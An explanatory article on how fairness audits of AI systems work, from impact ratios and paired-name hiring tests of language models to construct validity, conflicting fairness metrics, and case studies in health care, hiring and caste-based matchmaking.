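# Auditing AI systems for fairness and the social and cultural knowledge it requires

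## What a fairness audit is and how it measures bias

A fairness audit is a structured check of whether an AI system disadvantages or demeans particular groups of people. The system may rank job applicants, estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, label photographs or write text about people. The auditor may work for the company that built the system or may be an outsider, such as a regulator, a journalist or a graduate student. Nearly all audits work by comparing how the system treats people from different groups.

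The method is older than AI. After US civil rights laws banned racial discrimination in housing and employment in the 1960s and 1970s, auditors sent actors of different races to ask about the same kinds of apartment, using the same script and stating similar incomes. Landlords turned the Black actors away more often and quoted them higher rents (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, *Making Algorithms Public*, 2024). *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022) summarises a history by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy that starts earlier, with activist research of the 1940s and 1950s. Communities organised and ran those early audits with researchers' support. This took a lot of work, and researchers later moved to correspondence studies, in which they send employers fictitious applications and have no real applicants to train or consult.

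Many AI audits developed from the later, cheaper form of audit. A technical audit computes measures on a system's data or outputs, and auditors can complete it without involving anyone from the affected group.

### Who carries out the audit

The developer's own staff can audit a system, the developer can hire a firm to do it, or an outsider can do it uninvited. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls these first-, second- and third-party audits, based on whether the auditor has a contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) instead uses "third party" only for an independent body engaged specifically to carry out an audit, usually against standards fixed in advance. It also notes that, by convention, unsolicited work by journalists, academics and non-profits does not count as auditing. The terms "developer", "hired firm" and "outsider" avoid this ambiguity.

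The choice of auditor matters because auditors with more access tend to have less independence. A developer's staff can see the model, the data and the records of its use, but Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, warn that internal audits can also produce false assurance, or "audit washing". Hired firms depend on the client to set the scope of their work. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, paid an independent firm for an audit that found no bias, but Geiger and colleagues point out that HireVue excluded its most controversial features, including facial analysis. Outsiders choose their own questions but usually have to rely on what they can observe. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) credits such audits with bringing flaws to public attention and proposes a more formal kind that gives the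 auditor a right of access.

### Two kinds of harm

Auditors look for two kinds of harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system denies someone a good or an opportunity, such as a job or a benefit. A representational harm occurs when a system's output stereotypes, demeans, misdescribes or leaves out a group. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) mentions an example of each, without using these labels. An automated hiring system does allocative harm when it recommends applicants of some races, genders or ages more often than others. A search engine did representational harm when it showed ads for arrest records in response to names given mostly to African American babies, but not to other names. The search itself denied no one a job, but the ads associated Black-sounding names with criminal records.

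One kind of harm can lead to the other, since an employer who sees the advertisement may reject the applicant. Auditors can count rejected applications much more easily than demeaning pictures or sentences, because deciding what is demeaning takes judgment.

### Comparing outcomes across groups

The simplest procedure uses decisions that the system has already made, or makes on a sample of real cases. The auditor picks a decision to study, settles which outcome is the favourable one, chooses the groups to compare, sorts the cases by group, and works out how often each group gets the favourable outcome. A fairness metric then turns those rates into a single number. For hiring, the usual metric is the impact ratio:

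impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

where the selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.36, and the women's impact ratio is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72.

A common threshold is 0.80, known as the "four-fifths rule". It comes from guidelines adopted in 1978 by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies. Under the guidelines, agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a disproportionate effect on a group (EEOC, 2024). The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional because they allow for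 liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent (Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). The EEOC then planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Experts interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) said employers should not treat this as permission to stop checking. The calculation itself does not depend on the law, and auditors outside the United States use it too.

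The tool in the example falls short of the threshold because women advanced at 72% of the men's rate. At the men's rate, 14 more women would have advanced. Only four more would have raised the ratio to 0.80 and met the threshold, but a gap of ten percentage points would have remained. The EEOC's *Select Issues*, its 2023 guidance on AI hiring tools, describes four-fifths as "merely a rule of thumb".

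The ratio also doesn't show whether the difference could be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, a standard significance test on these figures gives a p-value close to the conventional 5% cutoff, above or below it depending on the version of the test. With ten men and ten women, selecting five men and four women gives a ratio of 0.80, and rejecting one more woman lowers it to 0.60. Under the guidelines, a ratio below the threshold might not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above it might count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

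An auditor also cannot tell from the 0.72 ratio alone why the tool selected women less often than men. The women may have had different qualifications, or the tool may have marked down something more common among women, such as a career break. The wording of the job advertisement may have already put off the strongest female candidates, who would then be missing from the data. The ratio can also hide differences among women. If half the women were white and half Black, and the tool selected 28 of the 50 white women and 8 of the 50 Black women, the overall ratio would still be 0.72, but the selection rates would be 56% for white women, 50% for men and 16% for Black women. An auditor who did not separate the women by race would report a moderate problem for all of them.

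A person also has to judge whether a higher ratio means a group is treated better or worse. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) applied the formula to COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. African American defendants received a medium or high risk rating 1.81 times as often as other defendants. The system passed because 1.81 is above 0.80, even though the formula assumes that the outcome it counts is desirable and these ratings are undesirable.

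When auditors can later check whether a system's predictions were correct, they can compare its errors across groups as well as its outcomes. Journalists at the US non-profit ProPublica did this for COMPAS in 2016, checking its risk scores against defendants' criminal records over the following two years. According to Geiger and colleagues, among defendants with similar records and backgrounds, the software was almost twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk. Different metrics can produce conflicting results from the same data, so choosing among them is itself a judgement.

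### Sending paired inputs

A gap in real outcomes between groups may reflect some other difference between them. A paired-input audit rules this out by design. The auditor writes a case, makes a copy that differs only in a sign of identity, submits both to the system, and records whether the answers differ, then repeats the process many times.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a large audit of this kind on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real US job postings and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The names came from lists that economists had used in earlier experiments on human employers. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time and instructed it to act as a hiring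 manager and answer only yes or no to whether it would offer a phone interview. This gave 24,024 complete pairs per model.

Most pairs get the same answer twice and so carry no information about a gap. The test rests on the pairs that split. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, there were 1,396 of these: 953 in which only the White-named candidate got a yes and 443 in which only the Black-named candidate did. The difference of 510, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired data, compares the two counts with the even split that chance would produce:

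χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above about 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation here. By contrast, each of the 13 later models, the newest from April 2026, showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. For comparison, a field experiment at 108 large US companies, published in 2022, found that human recruiters favoured White names by 1.6 points.

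Whether an audit finds bias, and in which direction, depends on what the auditor asks the model to do. On the same yes-or-no task, ten of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues also tested for gender favoured women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. On average, all five gave the male version a higher salary, with a gap of $899 for GPT-4o-mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter. Some of the gap comes from wording, because the male versions also described the candidate in terms like "decisive" and the female ones in terms like "empathetic". When the researchers held the wording constant in a further test of four models, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of them in the recruiter's role, but in only one in the role of a senior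 expert.

Other replications have found less bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons stayed significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the applicants' names.

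A model may also fail to detect the sign of a person's group. Keita and colleagues signalled ethnicity through names, affiliations and, for some groups, languages, then asked four models to identify the group. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time. They identified the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White versions 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. If an audit using such materials found no gap for Native American applicants, the auditor could not be sure that the model had identified anyone as Native American.

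### Scoring a model on a fixed test set

In one kind of audit, the auditor, or more often someone else beforehand, assembles a set of test items, decides the correct answer to each, and tags the items by group. The auditor then runs the items through the model, marks its outputs against the answer key, and compares the scores across groups. For a language model, an item might mention two people from different groups and ask which of them is bad at mathematics, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is "cannot tell", and a model that keeps naming the person from one group loses points for stereotyping. This method is attractive because anyone can rerun the same items on later models.

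Gender Shades, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, is the best-known early audit of this type. They tested three commercial systems that labelled faces as male or female, using photographs sorted by gender and skin tone. According to Balakrishnan, error rates reached 34% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised improvements, and a follow-up two years later found no significant differences in accuracy for the systems in the original audit.

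The finding depended on crossing the two categories. A hypothetical classifier that gets 34% of darker-skinned women wrong and 1% of everyone else would have an overall error rate of about 9% on a test set with equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned women and men. An auditor who split the faces by gender alone would report a 17.5% error rate for women, and one who split them by skin tone alone would report the same rate for darker-skinned people, so both would miss the 34% rate for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru, who are both Black women, had a reason to look where the two categories overlap. But because they sorted faces only as male or female, their audit could not measure how such a system treats people who are neither.

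A good score on a fixed set of questions also may not carry over to real use. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) that found negligible bias in models' answers to benchmark questions, but the most pronounced bias when models were asked for advice on salary negotiation.

### What the auditor has to know beforehand

All three procedures require someone to decide which groups to compare, which signs mark a person as belonging to a group, and which answers count as demeaning. No calculation can make these decisions, and audit tools help less with them than with the calculations that follow. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and found 126 for analysing a system's performance and 45 for discovering harms. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on the access auditors need, explicitly treats what to test for as already decided.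 But when Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at ten major companies, they heard that product teams often struggled to anticipate which subgroups and forms of unfairness they should consider.

Much of what they lacked was sociocultural knowledge, which covers a community's divisions, its signals of identity, the stereotypes about it, its norms and its history. An auditor with this knowledge can tell that a surname indicates religion in one country but little in another, or that a seemingly friendly description repeats an old insult. People can acquire it through study, long acquaintance with the community or growing up in it. Lived experience is the narrower knowledge someone has from having been in a situation, such as applying for jobs under a name that employers associate with crime.

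Group membership, personal experience and expertise are different, and an audit that needs one may recruit for another. A Black woman who has worked for the same family firm since leaving school belongs to a group that a hiring audit should examine, but no screening tool has ever rejected her. A white man with a long gap in his employment record may know that kind of rejection well. An economist who has spent a career sending out matched résumés knows more than either of them about how often it happens, but may never have had to wonder whether an employer rejected them because of their name.

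## Judgements that measurement cannot make for the auditor

Before an auditor can measure fairness, someone has to decide what the system is for, what its numbers represent, which kind of equality matters, which cases to average together and where the audited system ends. Any of these decisions can change the audit's conclusion. Sometimes the law or the developer has already made them, and sometimes auditors make them by default, without noticing that they had a choice.

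### What the system is for

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to score patients by how much they are likely to benefit. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outsiders, they could also see the software's inputs and what it had been trained to predict. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and primary-care doctors considered the others above the 55th for a place.

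The makers had left race out of the inputs and trained the software to predict the cost of each patient's care. It did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predictions with costs would have found almost no difference between the groups to report.

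Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. These gaps arose because care for Black patients costs $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty, distance from a clinic, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices may all contribute to the difference in cost. Accurate predictions of cost therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were.

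The study's best-known figure, that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The study's researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used recorded illnesses, which a working model would have to predict. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) instead presents the figure as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But when the study's researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled their share, a large effect but well short of 46.5%.

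Cost was a defensible target because the programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the accuracy of ten leading products. But choosing between cost and chronic conditions as the target involves a trade-off. The patients that the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending and 10.5% of active chronic conditions. For the model that predicted chronic conditions, the figures were 12.1% and 14.8%. Even with these figures, a hospital still has to decide how much weight the programme should give to saving money and how much to treating the sickest people.

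Once somebody had questioned the target, ordinary statistics were enough to show the harm and reduce it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu worry that audits usually begin after an institution has chosen its objective, and so can certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. An auditor who asks that last question may conclude that the system should not exist in any form, as critics argued about Amsterdam's plan to score welfare applications.

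### What the numbers stand for

Medical need is what social scientists call a construct, something that people cannot observe directly. To measure it, somebody has to choose an observable stand-in, such as medical bills, and assume how the two are related. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms researchers find in algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its stand-in. To find such mismatches, they use construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the intended concept, which they divide into seven aspects.

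| Aspect | What the auditor asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's effectiveness score goes from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the concept fully, and nothing else? | Medical costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures that researchers have already validated? | A teacher gets a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal and colleagues |
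| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other concept? | A measure of social class turns out to match gender perfectly |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and White patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already have reason to believe? | People of lower social class should tend to have worse health |
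| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers "teach to the test" because their jobs depend on pupils' scores |

None of these has a yes-or-no answer, and some are easier to check by calculation than others. An auditor can spot the teacher's jump from 6 to 96 from the numbers alone, but a measure can be wrong even when it is stable and plausible.

In the health-care data, Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected automatically. The software seems to favour them when judged by the impact ratio used in hiring audits, because White patients were selected at only about 63% of the rate for Black patients, which fails the four-fifths test. The result looks wrong only to an auditor who knows how much more illness Black patients have. They averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions in this sample, against 1.2 for White patients, so that auditor would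 expect them to make up an even larger share of those selected.

Agreement between measures can also mislead an auditor. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with those of other tools that rely on arrests. An auditor might take that correlation as evidence that the scores are valid, when all the tools share the same flaw.

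Hiring tools need a stand-in for a good employee. If a developer used past salary, as *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes, the tool would treat existing gender and racial pay gaps as differences in quality. An auditor who then checked whether equally "good" applicants had equal chances would find that they did.

Auditors also bring constructs of their own, such as "stereotype" and "demeaning". A fixed test set turns these constructs into a set of correct answers, and some auditors now use a language model to do the scoring. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used this way. A model that gives the same score every time is reliable, but its scores may still have little to do with what the people concerned find demeaning.

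### Which equality to demand

Fairness is a construct too, and people disagree about what it means. Even when they accept the same data, their definitions can require incompatible results.

Suppose a tool examines two groups of 100 people and flags those it predicts will reoffend. In Group A, 50 people reoffend, and in Group B, 20 do. The tool has the same precision (the share of flagged people who reoffend) and the same recall (the share of reoffenders it flags) in both groups.

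| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Others | 50 | 80 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Others flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Recall | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders. Yet a person in Group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag as such a person in Group B. The gap follows from arithmetic. If p is the share of the group who reoffend, then

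false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision)/precision × p/(1 − p)

The first two terms are the same for both groups. The last is 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B, so the false-positive rates must differ by a factor of four.

An auditor can ask the developer to equalise the false-positive rates, but another measure will then differ between the groups. Flagging 12 more non-reoffenders in Group B would raise its false-positive rate to 20%, but its precision would drop to 0.50, meaning that half the people flagged there would not reoffend. Lowering Group A's rate to 5% while keeping its precision at 0.80 would mean catching only ten of its 50 reoffenders, while the tool still caught 16 of 20 in Group B. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that no system can avoid this kind of conflict except in special cases, such as perfect prediction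 or groups with equal rates of the outcome.

ProPublica objected to the racial gap in COMPAS's false positives. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that Black and White defendants labelled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims could be true. Jacobs and Wallach describe the dispute as one about values that the two sides argued in mathematical terms. They object to this partly because it hides the choice of values from the people most affected.

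The data cannot settle the matter because the table doesn't show what happens after a defendant is flagged. If a flagged defendant stays in jail before trial, each false positive is someone jailed needlessly, and a fourfold gap in that risk is hard to justify. If a flag leads to an offer of help with housing, a false positive costs some money, and an auditor might care more about the people the tool missed. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* makes a similar point about medicine, where the patients and the consequences of errors vary between settings.

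The counts of reoffenders may also be wrong. Suppose 50 people in each group reoffended, and the police arrested all of them in Group A but only 20 in Group B. An auditor working from arrest records would get the table above, with 30 reoffenders counted among Group B's 80 "others". The difference between the groups would come from policing. The auditor would need evidence from outside the table to detect this, for instance from people who know how the police treat each neighbourhood.

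Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, go further and argue that the standard metrics reflect Western ideas of fairness. They also object to tests that use a majority group's results as the benchmark and treat any departure as a deficiency. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often another community's idea of fairness would change an audit's result. The arithmetic above supports the narrower claim that an auditor who reports one metric has chosen among conflicting ideas of fairness.

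### Which cases to average together

Suppose a vendor's software screens 100 Black and 100 White applicants for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers for finance jobs. It recommends 60 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for the finance jobs. Across both types of job, it recommends 45% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. For finance jobs alone, the ratio is 0.60.

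*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses these two kinds of job to explain how a vendor's overall figures can hide discrimination. It summarises *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Applicants the model did not recommend were unlikely to get any further.

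Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold for adverse impact. Pymetrics researchers had earlier published pooled results and found no difference large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

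They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. Those percentages are shares of applications, not of applicants as Stanford HAI's summary states. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group in those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

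The law helps with the choice here, because the US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. But New York City's sample calculation for its bias-audit law appears to merge data from all of a vendor's clients, which could hide the results for individual jobs.

Even a job-by-job audit would miss people who are rejected everywhere, because finding them requires following individuals across jobs. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Both figures are higher than they would be if the recommendations for each position were independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess among the 83,000 fictitious applications in the 2022 field experiment at 108 large US companies. People rejected everywhere may not share a legally protected race, sex or age, so somebody has to decide whether their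 exclusion is a fairness problem.

About 62% of applicants in the study did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups it compares, and the researchers could not tell whether rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law.

Splitting the data more finely also means that some positions will fail by chance. Correcting for multiple tests lowers the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Bommasani and colleagues report both figures and suggest that the uncorrected one may matter as much as the corrected one to a regulator deciding whom to investigate.

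The same problem arose at a public employment agency in Barcelona when jobs were divided by hours and pay. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies over five years. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted women at a rate of 9.0% and men at 11.9%, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 0.79 for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, while part-time and low-paid jobs showed no adverse impact on women. The contrast is partly between stages, since the overall figures cover hiring and the others cover shortlisting. Still, an auditor who checked only the overall hiring figures would have passed the system.

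### Where the system ends

Computer scientists handle complicated things by treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit, known as abstraction, misleads people who work on fairness, because the surroundings help determine whether an outcome is fair. They describe five traps:

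- **Framing:** leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome.
- **Portability:** moving a solution to a setting with different norms or conditions.
- **Formalism:** assuming that a formula can capture all of what people mean by fairness.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how people change their behaviour once the technology arrives.
- **Solutionism:** failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology.

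UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the list into questions for developers, such as which values might be neglected because nobody can quantify them.

In Barcelona, the software was one part of a seven-stage process. An employer wrote the vacancy, an agency staff member chose search terms, a commercial platform returned candidates, the same staff member drew up a shortlist, and the employer made the final choice. Nobody recorded the search terms or the reasons for rejecting a candidate, and the vendor did not disclose how it ranked people, even to the agency. An auditor who examined only the platform would miss what staff and employers did. The final outcome alone would not show whether the platform, the agency's staff or the employer had caused a gap.

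Galdón-Clavell compared the agency's records with the labour-force survey and found no candidates aged 55 or over in the records, although that age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. The usual calculation doesn't reveal their absence, because an impact ratio needs a selection rate, which can't be calculated for a group with no candidates. Older people may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them when cleaning the data.

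In the health-care study, doctors corrected only a small part of the problem with the software, although auditors often hope that people who make later decisions will correct it. The doctors made many of the final decisions about who joined the programme, so Obermeyer and colleagues could measure their effect. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled. A random draw among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%.

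A wider boundary means more work, and it may require access that an outsider does not have. There is also no obvious place to stop, since the schools that prepared the applicants and the landlords who decided where they could live affect who gets hired. The sensible boundary depends on who could act on the findings, because an employment agency can rewrite its search procedures but cannot reform the schools.

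### What calculation does well, and what it could do better

People affected by a system usually see only their own case. A Black patient just below the cutoff for extra care could not know that a healthier White patient was just above it. Professionals may not see much more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated its warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had received those alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the overall error rate.

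Technical audits are also repeatable. The health-care software's manufacturer could rerun the researchers' analysis on its own data, so the two sides did not have to argue over whose impression was right. Auditors can also run tests that would be impossible with human recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues had 495 pymetrics models assess the same 939 applicants, most of whom had really applied for only one or two jobs. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But in a simulation where people applied only to jobs connected to their original choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every job below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

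Because the calculations are the same each time, auditors can compare results across systems and over time. In Barcelona, for example, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. But shortlisting rates roughly halved for everyone over the same period, so the narrower gap may not mean that the agency treated women better.

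Some weaknesses of technical audits have statistical remedies. Auditors can monitor a system continuously, test each job separately, correct for multiple tests and collect the qualifications data that Barcelona's records lacked. They can even look for a badly chosen target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a tool called AEquity and tests it on health-care data with the same cost problem. With records for only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the tool could identify which of three targets produced the least bias: total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic conditions. But its users had to supply these candidates, and the tool could not have selected chronic conditions if no one had thought to count them.

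Jacobs and Wallach separate disagreements about how to measure an agreed idea of fairness from disagreements about which idea to adopt. Evidence can often settle the first kind. More data would not settle whether a court should equalise false-positive rates or precision, or how a hospital should weigh savings against sickness.

A shortage of data can have social causes. The Barcelona agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at a rate of 3.5%, compared with 11.9% for men, but it had only 285 records for non-binary candidates, so Galdón-Clavell treats the result as indicative. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but getting one may depend on how the registration form asks about gender and whether candidates expect discrimination if they answer. The agency's records cannot show how many people chose not to say.

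## What an auditor has to know about a community

The Barcelona agency could at least count its non-binary candidates, because its records had a category for them. The categories an auditor needs vary from place to place. So do the signs people use to tell which group someone belongs to, what a picture or phrase means to the people it depicts, and which accounts of the past people trust.

### Which divisions matter

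Caste is a hereditary ranking of communities in South Asia, and families maintain it largely by marrying within their own group. The classical order has four ranks: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Dalits, whom others used to call "untouchables", rank below all four. Indian law forbids untouchability, but caste still affects whom people marry, what they earn and how others treat them. In a 2012 national survey, about 5% of marriages were between people of different castes.

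An auditor used to American categories would miss a lot by treating caste like race, with Dalits as the disadvantaged group and everyone else as the comparison. *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an audit of AI matchmaking. The researchers took 200 anonymised profiles from Shaadi.com, an Indian matrimonial site, and made 25 versions of each by combining five castes with five income brackets. They asked five language models to rate every version from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. The prompt told the models to rate from the point of view of a 25-year-old of a stated caste, open to love but from a traditional family.

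Same-caste matches got the highest ratings, up to about 30% above the others. The table shows the pattern for one model, GPT-5-nano, when it rated women from a man's point of view. Each figure is the drop in the social acceptance rating, in points, when the woman was from a different caste than the man, other things being equal.

| Man's caste | Brahmin woman | Kshatriya woman | Vaishya woman | Shudra woman | Dalit woman |
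|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmin | – | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Kshatriya | 2.6 | – | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Vaishya | 2.5 | 2.3 | – | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Shudra | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 | – | 2.7 |
| Dalit | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | – |

For a Brahmin man, the penalty grows as the woman's caste gets lower. For a Dalit man, it is largest for a Brahmin woman. The rating depends mostly on the distance in caste between two people, so comparing one group with the rest hides most of the effect. Averaged over men of all five castes, the highest-rated women (Kshatriya) and the lowest-rated (Dalit) differ by only 0.23 points, so an auditor who looked at those averages would find almost nothing. The gap for men, rated from women's points of view, is larger, at 0.71 points. Income mattered much less than caste. For women, going from the top income bracket to the bottom one lowered the rating by 0.27 points.

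The prompt makes these ratings hard to interpret. Many traditional families do object to marriages between castes, so a model could produce the same numbers just by predicting their reaction. Naik and colleagues accept that the ratings depend on the stated perspective and do not show how the models would rate matches without it. The distinction may matter little for a matchmaking service, since ranking candidates by these scores would steer people towards their own caste either way. The pattern also varied between models. A small Qwen model gave fairly uniform ratings, while BharatGPT, a model tuned for India, still rated Dalits lower.

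Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, avoided the problem with a fixed test set of questions, such as which of two people is the criminal. As in the test sets described earlier, the right answer is "unknown" when the text gives no evidence. The score combines how often the model guesses with how often its guesses follow the stereotype:

bias score = share of answers that are guesses × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

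The eight open-weight models in the study (models anyone can download) had an average bias score of 0.60 for caste, the worst of the six kinds of identity tested. Socioeconomic status was next at 0.43. A model would score 0.60 if it guessed on 80 questions out of 100 and 70 of those guesses fit the stereotype, since 0.8 × (2 × 70/80 − 1) = 0.60. Adding an instruction to be fair and five worked examples brought the scores for gender, region, religion and socioeconomic status down to 0.04 or less, but the caste score fell only to 0.23.

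Two commercial models did better on caste without such help. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15, although they answered only 600 questions in total, across all topics. Some open models did badly even when the question named the caste. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 on those questions, while the open models averaged 0.05 across all named groups. Developers have apparently trained their models to be more careful about the groups that Western tests cover than about caste.

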